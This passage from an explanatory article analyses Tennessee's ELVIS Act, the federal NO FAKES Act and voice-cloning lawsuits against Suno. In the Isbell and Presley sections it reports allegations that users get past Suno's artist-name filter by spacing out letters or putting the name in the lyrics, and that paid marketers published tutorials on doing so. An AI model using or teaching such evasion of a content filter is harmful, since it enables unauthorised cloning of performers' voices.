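Laws passed since then are more likely to be preempted, but only as far as they reach expressive works. Most of California's SB 1111 should therefore survive, because it covers products and advertising. Arkansas and Montana passed their laws in 2025 and could lose any claims they created over replicas in songs or films. Byte Back treats New York's recent law on synthetic performers in advertisements as a closer question. That law probably survives too, because it covers invented performers who can't be recognised as a real person, and the federal bill preempts only laws that protect a real person's voice and likeness.

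The bill would most affect a state that copied the ELVIS Act now. The preemption clause would clearly cover claims under that state's law against people who post cloned songs, and the law would be too recent to qualify for the exception. The bill would therefore protect Tennessee's law but make it much less useful as a model for other states.

Some state legislators have already turned to the federal text instead. *Texas Senate Bill SB1960* (2025) uses the NO FAKES Act's term "digital replication rights" and begins its definition of a replica with the same words. A Senate committee in Texas approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025, three months after the cutoff.

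### Tennessee's law in the argument

People have used state laws like Tennessee's to argue both for a federal law and against federal interference. The U.S. Copyright Office called for a federal law in a July 2024 report on digital replicas, four months after Lee signed the ELVIS Act. It did so because existing laws were inadequate, narrow and inconsistent, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. By that reasoning, a strong law in one state doesn't solve the problem and may add to the inconsistency.

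Senator Blackburn has argued for a federal law on similar grounds. At a hearing of her subcommittee in May 2025, she called replicas a threat to the livelihoods of "all American artists and creators", Tech Policy Press reported in *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*.

But that same year Blackburn resisted a proposal to suspend state AI laws, which could have put parts of the ELVIS Act at risk. A compromise to block state regulation for five years collapsed during negotiations over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget law. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) traces a long feud between Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, to that episode.

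Blackburn's opposition to the moratorium is compatible with her support for the NO FAKES Act. The moratorium would have blocked state regulation without first creating a federal right, while the NO FAKES Act would create that right and leave Tennessee's law in place.

The White House has since supported federal action on replicas. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, said in May 2026 that the White House's National AI Framework had recommended the NO FAKES Act. Recommending that Congress protect people from replicas does not guarantee that a broader preemption law would spare state replica laws, so the exception in the NO FAKES Act matters to Tennessee.

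### The Senate vote and Cruz's objection

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, by a unanimous voice vote. Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri raised First Amendment concerns, and Alex Padilla of California pointed to the burdens on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). The sponsors agreed to keep working on the text before a floor vote.

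On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected. Raw Story, drawing on Politico, reports that Cruz asked whether the bill could apply to AI images like those Trump shares on social media, or to satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill didn't threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to work with Blackburn, but objected "at least as of now".

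The exclusions answer part of Cruz's concern because they include satire and parody, and a court would probably protect an obvious Onion joke. But the exclusion covers only "bona fide" satire that is "consistent with the public interest", and a platform will usually have to judge that before any court does. If the platform leaves up a video that doesn't qualify, it may owe damages. If it takes the video down, the person who posted it has to find a notary and then wait two weeks for a decision that the platform is free to refuse, which is nearly equivalent to a ban for a joke about that week's news.

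The penalty for false notices should deter some abuse, but a complainant who considers the exclusions in good faith and misapplies them owes nothing. Blackburn's answer about scams doesn't really address this problem, because the bill covers far more than scams. The sponsors could reduce it by requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, or by dropping the notary requirement.

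The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since June 24, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its own version when the Senate committee voted. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and the sponsors will need a fifth version. They would then have to decide whether to keep a cutoff date that is already two years old. Keeping it would put every state law passed since then at risk. A later date would protect some of those laws and give other states a reason to copy Tennessee before the new cutoff.

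## The music industry's campaign and its lawsuits

Most of the music groups behind the ELVIS Act now also support the NO FAKES Act. They want both because copyright protects songs and recordings but not the sound of a singer's voice.

### A hit song with borrowed voices

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays within days. Streaming services removed it after complaints from Universal Music Group, whose labels released both singers' music.

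Universal was in an awkward legal position because Ghostwriter hadn't copied a Drake song or taken the vocals from a Drake recording. Universal's copyright claim on YouTube reportedly relied on a short sample at the start of the track, a spoken tag identifying the producer Metro Boomin. Without that sample, Universal could still have argued that someone copied Drake's recordings to train the cloning software, but a claim about training doesn't clearly give anyone a right to take down the song.

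Consumer protection law helps only when the seller misleads buyers. A Michael Jackson fan sued Sony, alleging that an impersonator had sung several tracks on the posthumous album *Michael*. The California Supreme Court held that Sony's marketing statements about authenticity could be grounds for a lawsuit, and Sony later withdrew the songs and settled, according to the D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI*. A singer couldn't use that approach against someone who labels a cloned song as AI.

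### Who campaigned, and for what

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 40 groups, started in March 2023, a month before Ghostwriter's song. So the song didn't set off the campaign, but it gave the campaigners an example that legislators could listen to. The coalition wanted AI companies to get permission before using copyrighted works or performers' voices and likenesses. Its early members included:

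- the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record labels
- the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys
- SAG-AFTRA, which had its own dispute with the film studios over replicas

The RIAA lobbied for the labels, while SAG-AFTRA drew on its contracts with the studios and sponsored bills in California. The Recording Academy brought musicians to meet legislators, including at its annual lobbying event in Washington. The Nashville Songwriters Association International backed both the Tennessee and the federal bills, although neither gives songwriters any new rights in their songs.

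The campaigners presented Tennessee's law as a first step. When Lee signed the ELVIS Act, RIAA head Mitch Glazier said the association looked forward to more states and Congress acting quickly. But the senators' draft and the House bill were already public, so the industry was pursuing state and federal laws at the same time. Tennessee was its first win, and supporters could then cite the law in Washington.

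Artists and executives made their case to Congress. The country singer Lainey Wilson testified to a House subcommittee in February 2024. At a Senate hearing that April, the British singer FKA twigs described making an AI version of herself and objected to others doing so without her consent. Warner Music's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, testified at the same hearing. So did SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who described a deepfake of himself that circulated while union members were voting on their contract. The country singer Martina McBride testified in May 2025.

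Randy Travis, who appeared with the sponsors when they reintroduced the bill in April 2025, has himself benefited from voice cloning. A stroke in 2013 left him largely unable to sing, and in 2024 Warner released a new single that used AI to recreate his voice, with his consent. The industry wants to control this technology and get paid for its use rather than ban it.

Recent licensing deals reflect the same aim. In November 2025, Warner settled with Suno, whose AI software generates songs from written prompts. Music Business Worldwide reports that the deal gives participating artists and songwriters control over whether new AI songs use their voices. Udio, a Suno rival, has licensing deals with Universal and Warner and plans to let users make songs with the voices of artists who opt in.

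### How the federal coalition grew

The film studios were the hardest group to win over. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, who had criticised Tennessee's bill, also raised free speech concerns at the April 2024 Senate hearing. The association endorsed the NO FAKES Act three months later, when the senators formally introduced it. Disney, OpenAI and IBM supported that version too, and YouTube joined them in 2025.

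The studios got exclusions for films about real people and a preemption clause that would spare them some of the differences between state laws. In return, they accepted that a performer could sue over an unauthorised replica in a film, even if it was never used in an advertisement.

YouTube got the notice and takedown procedure but accepted a duty to remove later uploads of the same file. AI companies got protection for general-purpose tools but accepted liability for tools aimed at cloning specific people. The labels kept their right to sue, but the bill limits how long a living artist can license a replica. Successive versions of the bill show these trade-offs, but not who asked for each change.

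The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill because it expects platforms to remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

While the bill has been stuck in Congress, Taylor Swift, the Backstreet Boys and Lionel Richie have tried to register trademarks on their voices, although experts expect serious legal difficulties, according to Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. Others have gone to court, and three lawsuits now involve the Tennessee statute. The descriptions of the defendants' conduct below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

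### Johnny Cash and the tribute singer

The first of the three suits does not involve AI. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over a national advertising campaign that began that August. The estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to make the advertisement sound "as close as possible" to Cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). GW Law's catalogue of music disputes identifies the singer as Shawn Barker and the advertisement as "Go the Distance". Its entry for the case, which is in federal court in Nashville, lists a complaint but no ruling.

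The ELVIS Act's wording suggests that a human imitation counts as a "simulation" of a voice, and this case tests whether it does. The estate's claim is easier to make than one against an ordinary tribute act, because Coca-Cola used the imitation to sell drinks. The facts are similar to those in Bette Midler's case against Ford.

A win for the estate would therefore confirm that Tennessee's law covers human imitators, whom the federal bill leaves out. But it would resolve little about the most contested parts of the Act, such as whether a tribute singer can perform in a bar without permission or whether an AI company is liable for what its users make.

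### Jason Isbell and the name in the prompt

Jason Isbell, a singer-songwriter who lives in Tennessee, and three other musicians sued Suno in federal court in Boston on August 31, 2026. They want to represent musicians across the country whose names Suno accepts as prompts. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) contains 17 claims under state laws and none under copyright law.

The plaintiffs mainly argue that Suno took musicians' identities when it extracted the characteristics of their performances to train its models, and that it sells access to those identities by letting users request them by name. When someone typed only "jason isbell" into one version of Suno, it produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", with what the plaintiffs describe as Isbell's clear vocals and country twang. Typing "buddy guy" into another version produced a blues song whose vocals, they say, evoke Guy's.

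Suno says it blocks artists' names. The plaintiffs say the filter often fails and that users can evade it by putting spaces between the letters. They also allege that marketers paid by Suno published tutorials on how to get around the filter.

A fingerpicked Americana song is weak evidence because it could evoke hundreds of musicians, and the plaintiffs say they don't claim to own any genre. The name is better evidence, since they allege that in several tests it was the entire prompt. But a response to a name doesn't prove that the song has a "readily identifiable" voice, which Tennessee's definition requires. The plaintiffs say their claims hold even where the imitation is poor. That argument may work under laws that protect a person's identity in general, but it's weaker under the ELVIS Act's voice provision.

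Tennessee's law has a small role in the case. In the two short paragraphs of their claim under it, the plaintiffs use the statute's old name, the Personal Rights Protection Act, and describe a ban on "commercial or advertising purposes". Except that it covers voice, that ban is close to what the 1984 law already prohibited. The plaintiffs also list Tennessee among the states whose laws may be harder to apply to a whole class, partly because of the tool clause's "primary purpose and knowledge requirement".

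They give much more space to Illinois law, relying on the state's older ban on commercial use of a person's identity and its law on biometric data. They claim that Suno violated the biometric law by storing "voiceprints", measurements that can identify a singer, without written consent. They don't rely on the ban on digital replicas that Illinois passed after the ELVIS Act. For dead musicians in New York, they invoke that state's law on replicas.

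The case also exposes a possible conflict between labels and performers within the music industry's coalition. The ELVIS Act lets a label enforce an artist's rights, and labels have been signing deals with AI companies. The plaintiffs argue that a licence for a recording doesn't include the performer's identity. If they are right, Suno would need the performer's consent even for recordings it has already licensed from a label.

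Suno said that the claims lacked merit (Mehta, *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities*). It then asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). That argument is in some tension with Suno's public statements that it blocks artists' names, but it doesn't contradict them, because a company can block names and still maintain that it would be entitled to accept them.

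The judge denied the motion to dismiss, and The Chicks and 15 others joined the suit, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The denial lets the case continue, but it doesn't mean that Suno broke the law. The judge may not even have rejected Suno's free speech argument, because new plaintiffs usually join by filing an amended complaint, and judges often deny a motion against the old complaint simply because that complaint has been replaced.

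### Elvis Presley Enterprises and the tool clause

In the case that relies most directly on the ELVIS Act, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in federal court in Northern California on November 6, 2026. They submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples of Suno copying Presley's voice or their songs, and called the output "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness".

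*Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the suit combines voice claims with copyright claims over 859 works. The plaintiffs want damages, an injunction, a full record of Suno's training data and the destruction of unauthorised copies. They sued in California, but both publicity claims that So describes come from Tennessee law, one under the ELVIS Act and the other under the state's common law.

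Suno replied, "We do not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs" (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). It also said that outside companies screen the audio and lyrics users upload, and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards. The plaintiffs say that Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal as recently as October from lyrics containing his name (Costa, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). If so, a user could get past a filter on prompts by putting the name in the lyrics.

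The Act's tool clause may not cover Suno, though it seems the obvious part of the Act to use against an AI company. The clause applies to technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice, and most people presumably use Suno to make songs that have nothing to do with Presley. Fifty recordings, or even thousands, could show that Suno can imitate him without showing that this is its main function.

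The Presley plaintiffs could borrow an idea from Isbell's case and argue that a singer's name turns a general-purpose music generator into a tool for imitating that singer. But that reading would extend the clause to almost any capable music generator, so the word "primary" would barely limit it. The legislature's late addition of "particular, identifiable" also weighs against that reading.

The plaintiffs have a better option in the provision on making a voice available to the public. It has no primary purpose test, so it doesn't matter what else Suno can do, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the provision's own requirements are met.

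The voice in the plaintiffs' recordings is Presley's, and they describe it as "readily identifiable", the Act's wording. A judge or jury can listen to the recordings and decide whether it is.

**Suno made it available to the public.** Suno could argue that it gives each song to one user, who then decides whether to share it. The plaintiffs could answer that Suno offers its service to anyone and hosts songs on its website, where users can share links to them.

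**Suno knew that the use was unauthorised.** Suno presumably knows that it has no licence for Presley's voice, but it could say that it didn't know a particular song imitated him. Its filters could help either side, because they show that Suno tries to prevent imitations but also that it knows users ask for them. From now on, Suno will find it hard to claim that it doesn't know about the recordings in the lawsuit.

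The plaintiffs might also use the older provision on products and advertising, which now covers voices. Because Suno sells subscriptions, the plaintiffs could argue that Presley's voice is part of what it sells. His right should still be in force, since his records are still on sale.

### Whether copyright law blocks the voice claims

Suno could also make the preemption argument that Rothman raised about soundalikes. Isbell and the other plaintiffs anticipate it, arguing that a person's identity isn't a work of authorship, that it belongs to the performer even when a label owns the recording, and that states have a separate interest in protecting people. They cite the Midler case, in which the appeals court wrote, "A voice is not copyrightable," and a similar case that Tom Waits won against the snack company Frito-Lay.

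Those precedents should help the Presley plaintiffs, because they come from the appeals court that oversees the court where the plaintiffs sued. However, both cases were about advertisements, where the imitation helped sell something else. In a Suno song, the imitation is part of the music itself, which is closer to what copyright law covers. The same court ruled in 2006, in *Laws v. Sony Music*, that copyright law preempted a singer's claim over a licensed sample of her own recording.

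Isbell's decision to leave out copyright claims may help here. His side can accept Suno's position that its songs don't reproduce existing recordings, and argue that this proves the case is about people rather than copying. The Presley plaintiffs have a harder job because they accuse Suno of both copying songs and imitating a voice, and must persuade the court that these are separate wrongs.
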